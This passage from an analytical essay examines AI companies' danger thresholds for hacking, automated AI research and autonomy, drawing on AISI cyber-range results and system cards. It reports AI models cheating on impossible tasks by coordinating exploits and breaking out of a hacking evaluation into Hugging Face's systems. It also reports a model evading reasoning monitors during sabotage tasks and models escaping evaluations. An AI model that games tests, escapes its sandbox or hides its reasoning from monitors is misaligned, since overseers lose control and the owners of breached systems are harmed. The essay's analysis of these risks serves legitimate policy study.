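| OpenAI, Critical | "functional zero-day exploits"; "without human intervention"; "only a high level desired goal" | "cyberattacks", unless the target's owner has agreed |
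| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | none | "high impact cyber attacks"; "additional expected harm" |
| Amazon, Critical | "discover new, high-value vulnerabilities"; "automate the development and exploitation" | none |

Exploitation is in the middle column because defenders do it too. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems with permission, since a successful break-in proves that a weakness is real. If only finding and fixing flaws counted as defence, "exploitation" would move to the right and "discovery" would stay where it is. A very good automated penetration tester would probably meet both OpenAI's High wording and Amazon's, because neither depends on whether the target's owner agreed.

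Google's outcome-based level avoids this problem, though its staff must then estimate the harm from a model with the same underlying skills. Google recommends a middling level of security for such a model's weights, partly because automated defence could offset the damage if someone stole them, so the benefit of stricter security probably wouldn't outweigh the harm to innovation.

The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises OpenAI's High threshold as "pretty vague" and its Critical threshold as "extremely high", and points out that AI might make human hackers much more effective before it automates anything. The wording may soon change, as OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

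### Why the same skills serve repair and attack

To fix a bug in unfamiliar software, an agent reads the code, works out what it is meant to do, guesses where it goes wrong, and runs an experiment to test the guess. If the guess fails, the agent tries another, keeping track of what it has learned over many steps. An agent trying to break in does the same things, but exploits the flaw it finds instead of fixing it.

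Training strengthens these shared skills. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno explains why hacking ability has advanced faster than other dangerous abilities. Developers train models heavily on code and favour skills that are easy to check. A program's tests quickly show whether a repair worked, and a simulated break-in either succeeds or fails, so a developer can let a model make a huge number of attempts and reinforce whatever succeeded.

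Hacking also takes place entirely on computers, so a model that can plan an attack can often carry it out as well. In biology, general gains in models' ability have improved written plans without clearly improving results. In one study that Musheno describes, non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work.

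### A flaw in a widely used library

A library is ready-made code that many programs include. Suppose that phone apps, online shops and hospital record systems all use the same library to read image files. Each file begins with a number giving its size, and the library doesn't check that the number is correct. A file with a false size makes the library read parts of the computer's memory that it shouldn't.

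A model reviewing the library's code finds that the check is missing and predicts that a false size could cause trouble. It makes a file with a false size and runs the library on it, and the library crashes. The work up to this point is the same whether the user wants to repair the library or attack it, so someone watching the model could not tell which from the work alone.

The repairer then adds the check, reruns the library's tests and looks for the same mistake elsewhere in the code. The library's maintainers have to accept the change, and every program that includes the library has to be updated. This last stage can take months and depends more on organisations than on programming skill.

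After finding a crash, an attacker has more technical work left than a repairer, because a crash alone is of little use. The attacker has to use it to take control of a machine, get past other protections, find someone who still runs the old version, and move further into the network without being noticed. A repairer never needs to know how to avoid detection or misuse other people's accounts. But a repair protects only those who install it, and the attacker needs only one target who hasn't.

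Publishing a fix also shows everyone where the flaw was, so defenders have to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. This is one reason Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities in exposed systems within hours, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

Musheno gives a small piece of evidence that AI finds flaws more readily than it repairs them. In a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. If each patch repaired a different one of the 18, seven flaws went unfixed. The numbers are too small to support a general rate.

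Defenders do have one advantage when a company keeps its code private, because they can show it to the model and outsiders can't. XBOW, a company that tests security by attacking its clients' systems, had ten experts try Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. The model missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Defenders lose that advantage when the code is public, as it is for many libraries that other programs depend on.

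### How AISI measures hacking skill

AISI's doubling times come from a time-horizon benchmark. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. AISI sets the rate at 80%. The tasks include attacking websites and reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. Each model gets at most 2.5 million tokens per task, and the longest task would take a human expert 12 hours, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

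A doubling time of *d* months multiplies the horizon by 2^(12/*d*) in a year. The estimates compare as follows:

| Skill and source | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | about 2.8 times |
| Hacking, AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | about 5.9 times |
| Software engineering, METR | 4.2 months | about 7.2 times |

The gap between AISI's later figure and METR's is much smaller than AISI's revision over three months, so it gives little reason to think coding skill is growing faster than hacking skill. Both estimates may already understate how fast hacking skill is growing. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did significantly better than the 4.7-month trend and completed nearly all of the longest tasks, even with the token limit. AISI said it was unclear whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Its benchmark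 had also become too easy to measure them well. ITPro quotes AISI's warning that time horizons are "inexact predictors" because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily do some that people find hard.

AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended corporate network, which would take human experts about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network. An early version of Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts, as did GPT-5.5, and a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the later Mythos version would have come out at least that far ahead of the early one by chance nearly one time in five, even if the two were equally good. The later version also completed 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower,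 a seven-step attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before.

Long attacks turn small gains in reliability into large gains in results. Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance that an attack succeeds by multiplying the chances of its stages, each worked out on the assumption that the earlier stages succeeded. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones had the same chance *p*, the chance of finishing would be

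*p*³².

A model that gets each step right 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its attempts at a 32-step attack, and one that manages 98.4% would finish 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry a failed one, so these are not estimates of how reliable Mythos is. But the same arithmetic applies to a 32-step programming job, so a developer that makes its agent slightly more reliable for programmers may also make it complete far more attacks.

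### Zero Energy

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on December 1, 2026, reports results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built the range over five months with the security firm SpecterOps and deliberately did not plant a way in. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The models began on a machine connected to the network, without passwords, and had to take administrative control of the company's research systems.

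GPT-6.2 Astra finished Zero Energy in all 12 attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 at OpenAI's public prices. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship from the summer, failed every time. AISI had not expected any public model to finish Zero Energy in 2026.

The models succeeded by forming hypotheses, designing experiments, combining what they had learned from different systems and building or repairing their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. A software engineer would work in much the same way to track down an obscure fault in a large program.

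Zero Energy also resembles the second route in OpenAI's Critical wording, in which a model, given only a goal, devises and carries out a new attack on a hardened target. OpenAI rates both Astra models as Critical. But the simulation was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one Windows protection, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

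Most importantly, no human security team was watching, and Haigh said the results gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable one. Zero Energy therefore shows a lot about the skills that attackers share with engineers but much less about concealment, which only attackers need. AISI also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and it expects that better tools, bigger budgets or human guidance could improve the results.

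### Trained for hacking, or a by-product of coding?

A test score shows how well a model hacks but not how it learned to. The later version of Claude Mythos Preview may have beaten the earlier one because Anthropic trained it on hacking, because its coding and autonomy had improved generally, or by chance. Labels in press reports don't help much either, since a general-purpose model may have been trained on plenty of hacking exercises. ITPro calls Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 "security-focused", while Help Net Security describes the Astra models, which did even better, as general-purpose.

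Some evidence supports the by-product explanation. In its August 2026 announcement about Astra, OpenAI reported "significant advancements in agentic coding and cybersecurity" from the same few days of testing. That fits a common cause, though OpenAI might simply have worked on both skills.

The behaviour of other OpenAI models earlier in the year is stronger evidence. According to one timeline that CSIS cites, OpenAI accidentally set models in training some impossible tasks, and the models used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat, although nobody had told them to hack anything. Hacking was evidently one way they knew to get a task done. The timeline doesn't establish whether they had practised it in earlier training, so it supports the by-product explanation but doesn't settle the matter. Weeks later, in July, some OpenAI models broke out of a hacking evaluation and into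 the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The break-in by itself is little evidence about whether coding skill spills over into hacking, because the models were already taking a hacking test.

Other developers have followed the same path. AISI found that two recent models whose weights anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hack about as well as the leading closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. Rivals would probably struggle to catch up so regularly if strong hacking depended on one company's undisclosed methods. But they could also be training on the leading models' answers, and might have copied the skill that way rather than gained it through general progress.

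If hacking skill comes only from hacking exercises, a developer can keep it low by leaving them out of training, though the model will be less useful to security customers. If it comes with coding skill, leaving them out will only delay when a better coding model reaches the threshold.

### What correlations can show

Another way to approach the question is to compare many models on many tests. If models that score well on one test also score well on nearly all the others, a single general ability may explain most of the differences between them. In the simplest version,

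coding score = *a* × *g* + *s*
hacking score = *b* × *g* + *t*

where *g* is the model's general ability, *a* and *b* are how strongly each test depends on it, and *s* and *t* are skills specific to each test. If the specific skills are unrelated to each other and to *g*, and all scores are on a standard scale with a variance of 1, the correlation between the two tests is *a* × *b*. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *a* and *b* are both 0.9. General ability then accounts for 0.9² = 81% of the variation in each score, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.81.

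A hacking threshold would then also apply to many of the best coding models. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.81 means that about 57% of the models in the top tenth for hacking would also be in the top tenth for coding, compared with 10% if the skills were unrelated. A danger test that follows general ability this closely largely measures how good a model is overall, so a threshold based on it would partly limit the best models of any kind.

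Some of the correlation would come from the passage of time, because newer models have had more computing power and better training, so they beat older ones at most things. AISI's hacking horizons and METR's software horizons have both risen steeply since late 2024, so they would correlate strongly even if separate teams had trained the two skills on separate data. A fairer test is whether, among models of about the same age, the unusually good coders are also unusually good hackers.

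GPT-5.6 Sol offers a partial check of this kind. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Sol led Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of multi-step command-line work, when OpenAI began the model's limited release in June 2026. Irregular, a security lab that tested Sol for OpenAI, found it only slightly better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Sol found unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices, but it struggled against well-defended targets and couldn't carry out a complete attack on its own in OpenAI's tests. It then failed Zero Energy in every attempt.

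So a model can lead in one kind of coding work while lagging in its ability to mount a full attack, but that doesn't make the skills independent. Sol found flaws, which both repairers and attackers need to do, but it fell short in the later stages, which need many more steps to go right. The Astra models passed Zero Energy a few months after Sol's release. The simplest reading is that full attacks are harder than most coding jobs, so models improve on coding benchmarks first and on attacks later. However, one model is weak evidence for a rule, and nobody can tell from Sol alone how much hacking practice OpenAI gave it.

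### Separating the skills in one model

Even a perfect correlation across models would not show whether a developer could lower one skill in a single model and keep the other. Taller people weigh more on average, but a person can lose weight without getting shorter. Companies chose which models to build, and they had commercial reasons to improve both coding and security work. Testing whether the skills can be separated requires reducing one model's hacking ability, by retraining it or blocking requests, and measuring what happens to its coding.

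In the library example, concealment and the misuse of stolen accounts have little to do with ordinary programming, so a developer could probably suppress them without customers noticing much. A developer would find it much harder to give up the ability to read unfamiliar code and spot what is wrong with it, because programmers pay for that.

How much this would help a model stay below a threshold depends on how the threshold is worded. One of OpenAI's routes to High requires both discovery and exploitation, so a model that found flaws but couldn't exploit them might not qualify that way. Programmers could still use the model to find and fix mistakes. Penetration testers couldn't use it to prove that a flaw is dangerous, and a company with hundreds of suspected flaws would have a harder time deciding which to fix first.

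## Is automated AI research a danger sign, a business plan or both?

A developer could keep a model poor at hacking and lose only some customers, but keeping it poor at AI research would mean giving up the tool its own staff use to build the next model. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to automate much of their research, but they and Google DeepMind also have a danger threshold for that ability.

### How the companies word their thresholds

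OpenAI's "AI self-improvement" category covers an AI system's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. A model reaches the High level when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024.

OpenAI's Critical level means recursive self-improvement, which the company equates with fully automated AI research and development. A model reaches this level if it meets either of two indicators. The leading indicator is being "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is causing a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, and keeping this up "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives the example of a generation in four weeks, which implies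 that one took about 20 weeks in 2024.

In the April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anterola and colleagues quote, a model crosses the threshold when two conditions hold. Anthropic must see or expect AI capabilities improving at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and it must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, explains much of the doubling. Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic says this is a stricter condition than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input doesn't necessarily give twice the progress.

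As worded in September 2025, Google DeepMind's threshold applies when a company has used the model to speed up AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It doesn't specify a numerical rate of acceleration.

Except for OpenAI's leading indicator, these thresholds measure how a company's research changes after its staff start using a model. The same model could therefore reach High at a company whose researchers use it all day and stay below High at one that hardly uses it.

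### Why faster research counts as a danger

Faster research injures nobody by itself, but OpenAI is concerned that new abilities and risks could appear faster than its staff can find and deal with them, possibly to the point where people lose control of the system. Anterola and colleagues add that existing defences against misuse may not keep up with threats from newer models, and that the models might become harder to understand.

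Suppose a developer needs eight weeks, an invented figure, to test each new generation and fix the problems it finds. If a generation arrives every 20 weeks, as in OpenAI's 2024 example, the developer finishes with 12 weeks to spare. If one arrives every four weeks, the developer can deal with only six or seven of the 13 that arrive in a year. Any fixed testing time causes the same problem once it exceeds the gap between generations.

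The calculation assumes that AI doesn't also speed up testing. OpenAI hopes it will, since an automated AI researcher could also work on safety. But some checks are hard to speed up. A trial that measures whether novices can complete laboratory work takes as long as the laboratory work does, and outside evaluators and governments have their own schedules.

Early evidence also suggests that stronger models are harder to monitor. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI monitors for signs of bad behaviour. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also found that Astra behaved better overall than Sol, so these findings concern how well people could catch misconduct, not how often it happens.

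OpenAI meant its High threshold to be the early milestone. It reasons that safety research and security must be well advanced by then to be ready at the Critical threshold.

### What the companies plan to build

OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it wanted an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable automated researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The Information called the automated researcher a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI.

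OpenAI said on September 6, 2026 that it had met the first target. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the intern as a system that can do clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Before June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, the organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

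OpenAI's plan for 2028 comes close to the point where the company would halt development. It wants a system that can advance AI research under human supervision. If that system were better than the best human scientists, it would fit the leading indicator for Critical and trigger the halt. OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to get safely all the way to full recursive self-improvement, and it says that building useful research tools doesn't commit it to pursuing rapid self-improvement.

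Meanwhile, OpenAI is hiring people to prepare for automated AI research. Its job advertisement for a *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* lists tracking "progress toward automation of technical staff" among the duties, so that OpenAI can decide how much to invest in safety and security. A rise in that measure would be progress on the company's research plan, but also a warning to its safety team.

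Anthropic calls the goal "closing the loop", the stage when agents could build and train models themselves. A timeline in the company's *When AI builds itself* dates that stage only "20XX?". It describes Anthropic's present stage as autonomous agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

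In thezvi's reading, the same phrase is central to Anthropic's share prospectus. The prospectus says that Anthropic will lose to rivals if it doesn't close the loop. That warning is weaker evidence of what managers believe than the money they spend, because companies fill prospectuses with possible risks, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* came out in June 2026, days after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares. Fortune (2026) described it as a call for an industry-wide pause. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a milder proposal, for a verifiable global mechanism through which laboratories could slow or temporarily pause together. Some researchers suspected a sales pitch. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology wrote that the big companies were "jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement'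 hype train", according to Scientific American. A company about to sell shares gains from sounding close to a breakthrough. If the companies are exaggerating, their models are further from the thresholds than they suggest, but they are still selling automated research to investors.

### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure's accuracy depends on how well Claude judges its own role.

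Even an accurate 26% would not say how much faster Anthropic's research is going, and its threshold is about speed. The Next Web reports that, as Claude writes more code, human review of that code has become the constraint. Anthropic compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says speeding up one part of a job exposes the next-slowest part. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s* and the rest stays as it was, the whole job speeds up by

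1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If the 26% that Claude leads took no time at all, and nothing else changed, the whole would go

1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times

as fast. That is well short of double. In reality Claude also helps with the work that people lead, which raises the figure, and people still spend time supervising the work that Claude leads, which lowers it.

The same formula gives the share of research work a company would have to automate to reach the thresholds. Fortune reports that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. If we generously assume that AI makes the automated work eight times faster, that work would have to be about 57% of the total to double the overall speed. A fivefold speed-up would require about 91%, leaving 9% for work that still has to wait for a person or a computer.

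OpenAI says that computing power limits research progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. It also reports that high-level planning is still a very small fraction of what its agents write, and that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Over the past six months, over half of the tasks lasting four to eight hours that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

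### Has OpenAI reached its own High level?

OpenAI defines its intern target differently from its High threshold. The target only requires a model to be able to do certain tasks, while High depends on the model's impact on every researcher in the company. A strong mid-career engineer would also usually be expected to handle badly defined jobs, whereas an intern is given well-defined ones.

The 3.1 agent-workdays could suggest that OpenAI has already passed the High threshold. By hours alone, each researcher has about three assistants. If a day of agent work were worth about a third of a strong engineer's day (1 ÷ 3.1 ≈ 0.32), the average researcher would have the equivalent of one such engineer.

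This inference has two problems. First, running time is a poor measure of useful work, because an agent that spends the night watching a training run may count for many hours. eWeek similarly argues that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Second, use is very uneven. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 a day of computing at OpenAI's public prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. An average of one engineer per researcher could mean that a few researchers have ten and many have almost none, while High refers to every researcher.

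OpenAI's own tests suggest that Astra is below High in self-improvement. Its system card, published on September 3, three days before the intern announcement, describes five such tests. In one, models try to find 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments that took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Astra scored 78.05%, equal to 32 of the 41, which OpenAI says is below its "indicative threshold" for High. Later that month, OpenAI said that two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, do not reach High in self-improvement either, although it treats both as High in hacking and biology.

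Another of the tests gives a model one powerful chip and asks it to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The score is the percentage reduction in training time. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, but OpenAI cautions that success at this scale doesn't show that a model could run the training of a frontier system.

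So the intern claim and the below-High test results can both be true. It is less clear whether these tests can show that a model has reached High, because debugging is one task and the threshold is about the effect on a whole workforce. To measure that effect directly, OpenAI would have to compare its researchers' output with what they would have produced using only the tools of 2024.

### One year of progress under two tests

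Measuring speed is also awkward at the higher levels. Anterola and colleagues show that OpenAI's fivefold test and Anthropic's twofold test can require the same amount of extra progress. A year at double speed gives 12 months of progress beyond the normal 12. Three months at five times normal speed also give 12 extra months, because each month adds four. The two tests match only if the "several" months in OpenAI's test means three, and OpenAI doesn't give a number.

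Even then they can classify the same year differently. The table below measures progress in normal months, the time it would have taken at the old speed. It assumes that "several months" means three and that AI caused all the acceleration. It applies Anthropic's test to the average speed observed over the year.

| What happened in the year | Normal months of progress | Average speed | Anthropic's twofold test | OpenAI's fivefold test |
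|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double speed throughout | 24 | 2.0 times | met | not met |
| Fivefold for three months, normal for nine | 24 | 2.0 times | met | met |
| Fourfold throughout | 48 | 4.0 times | met | not met |
| Fivefold for two months, normal for ten | 20 | 1.7 times | not met | not met |
| Fivefold for three months, half speed for nine | 19.5 | 1.6 times | not met | met |

The fourfold year is the most troubling row, because a company would make four years of progress in one without ever meeting OpenAI's lagging indicator. It might meet the leading indicator if someone judged that a superhuman research scientist had caused the speed-up. The last row shows the opposite fault, where a short burst followed by a slump triggers OpenAI's test but not Anthropic's. Anthropic can also act on what it expects, so it could treat the burst as a crossing if it thought the pace would last.

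Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for all companies, a speed at least five times the trend over at least three months. They measure it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 in November 2025, 134 days earlier. That is a rate of about 43.6 points a year. From Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet the rate was about 16.4, so progress had sped up by a factor of

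43.6 ÷ 16.4 ≈ 2.7.

The rate for Mythos is therefore well below fivefold but above Anthropic's twofold mark. That alone doesn't put Mythos over Anthropic's threshold. The faster pace covered only a little over four months, and if the rest of a year had gone at the old speed, the year's average would have been about 1.6 times that speed. Anthropic's wording also requires that automation caused the acceleration, and nobody can tell from benchmark scores whether it did or whether Anthropic used more computing power.

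The result also depends heavily on the baseline. If the old rate had been 22 points a year instead of 16.4, the estimated speed-up would have been just under twofold. Anterola and colleagues read the scores from charts in Anthropic's system card, so the figures are approximate, and Anthropic chose a different mix of benchmarks than the public index uses. Their method also detects acceleration late, because a model's score reflects research done before the model existed. Any acceleration that the model itself causes appears only in its successors' scores.

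### Who decides, and how late

A forum essay, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that OpenAI's Critical level takes effect too late, that nobody can measure it, and that OpenAI certifies itself. It takes "several months" to mean six and estimates that about three years of progress would occur before the lagging indicator was met. Six months at fivefold speed is closer to two and a half years of progress, and three months at that speed is 15 months of progress. Either is a lot to allow before a halt, and the essay predicts that a company at fivefold speed would soon go even faster.

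In this category, High requires only stronger security controls. A company could therefore keep accelerating its AI research until it reaches Critical, even though OpenAI could argue that reaching High first gives it time to prepare.

The complaint about measurement is a strong one. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or say how to judge whether two are equal, and it gives no test for a superhuman research scientist. The essay points out that even for one of the best-measured trends, the time training algorithms take to double in efficiency, Epoch AI's estimate runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about a threefold range, so an apparent fivefold acceleration could partly be measurement error.

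According to the essay, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an outside evaluator. In the Astra card, Irregular reports its own hacking results and the biosecurity group SecureBio tests the biology safeguards, but the self-improvement section covers only OpenAI's own tests. Outside evaluation matters more for self-improvement than for hacking. An outsider can test hacking on a simulated network, but the effect on OpenAI's researchers happens inside OpenAI, and the company has the most to lose from a finding that it must stop.

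The essay also objects to a clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without similar ones. OpenAI's conditions for doing so include announcing the change publicly, staying more protective than the competitor and judging for itself that the change doesn't meaningfully raise overall risk.

The essay proposes halting development when METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. A fixed number would be much easier to enforce. But METR's tests were already close to their ceiling in May 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues, so someone would first have to build much longer tasks. The essay calls two months somewhat arbitrary. Its stronger point is that a company should commit to a number in advance.

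### What the skill is worth to a laboratory

A laboratory gets value from research skill mainly by using it, and OpenAI's dollar figures for its own use give a rough idea of the scale. Its median researcher uses $600 of computing a day at public prices, or about $138,000 over a year of 230 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile uses about $1.6 million a year. OpenAI's advertisement for the safety researcher offers a salary of $380,000 to $500,000, so its heaviest users may cost more in computing than in pay, at least at public prices.

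None of this is revenue, so limiting sales to customers would leave most of the value of AI research intact. Limiting internal use or training would directly reduce that value.

The same abilities bring in some revenue, because customers also buy the underlying coding skill. OpenAI reports that in January the largest share of its researchers' agent use went on writing research and infrastructure code. Its debugging test measures whether a model can search a large body of code, inspect experiments and work out why something failed, and a bank's software team pays for much the same skills. Customers less often buy judgement about which experiment to run next, and agents are still weakest at that. Companies also restrict customers from using their models to build rivals, which protects the companies' lead in research but doesn't make the models any less able to do it.

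### Does most of the value lie elsewhere?

Writing for the research organisation Epoch AI in 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy, not from automating research. If they are right, automated AI research will provide a small part of AI's value, and society should lose little by limiting it.

Anthropic's figures give the argument some support. The company had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to thezvi. If it paid each of them $500,000 a year in cash, an invented average that is probably too high, its wage bill would be $2.65 billion. Replacing all of them with Claude would save an amount equal to less than 8% of its $35 billion in revenue over the previous year. Far more people do other work than build frontier models.

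But wages are the wrong measure if research improves the product. Suppose automation let a company with $17 billion in quarterly sales, about Anthropic's level in the third quarter of 2026, release its next model two quarters early, and the model raised sales by a tenth. The gain would be $3.4 billion, more than the entire wage bill in the example. Better models also let AI do more kinds of ordinary work, so Erdil and Barnett could be right about where the value ends up while the companies are right that research is the quickest way to reach it.

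A company's position relative to its rivals can also matter more to it than the total value to the economy. If every developer doubled its research speed, none would gain on the others, but one that didn't speed up would fall behind. This could make automating AI research worthwhile for each company even if society got most of its benefit from office agents.

Limited computing power is the best reason to doubt these replies. More automated researchers add little if they are all waiting for chips to run their experiments. A chip running an experiment also can't serve a paying customer. If chips are scarce enough, selling agents for ordinary work could be worth more than using them for research, as Erdil and Barnett's position suggests. The companies still give scarce computing power to their researchers, though that could be a mistake.

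For a limit on dangerous abilities, what it stops matters more than where the economic value lies. A rule that banned only fully automated research, and let companies keep improving their models with human researchers, would spare most of the market that Erdil and Barnett describe. OpenAI's halt at Critical is broader because it would also delay the next generation of coding tools and office agents.

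## Is autonomy both what customers buy and what thresholds are meant to catch?

Autonomy is the ability to carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision. A user gives an autonomous model, or agent, a goal such as moving a company's website to a new system, and the agent chooses which files to open, which commands to run and what to do when something fails. Buyers like this because they can hand over a job and do something else. Safety researchers worry about the same lack of supervision, because an agent can do a lot of damage before anyone notices.

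### From self-replication to loss of control

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version of the policy, made "model autonomy" one of four tracked categories and graded it from low to critical. One early fear was autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers and keeps running there without help, which would make it hard to switch off.

OpenAI dropped autonomy as a tracked category in April 2025. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), long-range autonomy and autonomous replication could lead to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking. The company was still working out how the harm would come about and how to test for it. A model that could work alone for a week but was poor at hacking, biology and AI research would therefore cross none of that framework's thresholds.

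But autonomy still matters within the other thresholds, including OpenAI's Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, put Astra at that level and reported that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A model with the same knowledge that needed a person to steer it might reach only High. In hacking, then, autonomy can determine whether OpenAI may sell a model with safeguards or may have to halt its development.

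At CSIS, Musheno argues that an AI skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Many attackers are constrained by a shortage of skilled people. An AI agent eases that shortage for a criminal gang just as it does for a company that can't hire enough programmers.

The EU's Code of Practice addresses autonomy through loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. OpenAI follows the Code by including a risk tier for loss of control in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind asked whether a model could understand its own situation and act stealthily well enough to undermine human control.

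None of this wording depends on how long a task is. An agent that spends two weeks rebuilding a company's accounts, and stops when someone tells it to, hasn't escaped anyone's control. Customers want agents like that, and developers advertise them. Anthropic promoted Claude Opus 5.5 both as better at complex work and agentic coding and as a model that "attempted to circumvent boundaries around 85 percent less often", according to Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models*.

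A threshold for loss of control targets behaviour that no customer pays for, while a threshold for long-range autonomy would target the product itself. The two kinds of behaviour are still hard to separate, because an agent needs to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes both to finish a long job and to get around a restriction.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test, and other developers' models also escaped controlled evaluations. Some developers responded by pausing parts of their training.

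### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of autonomy is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR calculates it in five steps:

1. METR assembles a set of tasks, mostly in software. The original set ranged from one second to 16 hours of human work.
2. People with relevant expertise do the tasks. The length of a task is the average time of the successful human attempts, or an estimate if nobody succeeded.
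3. A model tries each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It works inside a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and shows it the results.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. The horizon is the task length at which the curve passes a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

The curve is logistic, which means that the chance of success on a task of length *t* can be written as

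1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 8 hours and *b* is 1, a value chosen only to keep the sums simple, the model succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore two hours. These hours describe how long a job takes a person. The model may finish it in minutes.

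OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes, meaning it could complete about half of tasks that take people that long. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster from 2024.

### A selling point, a forecast and a stopping line

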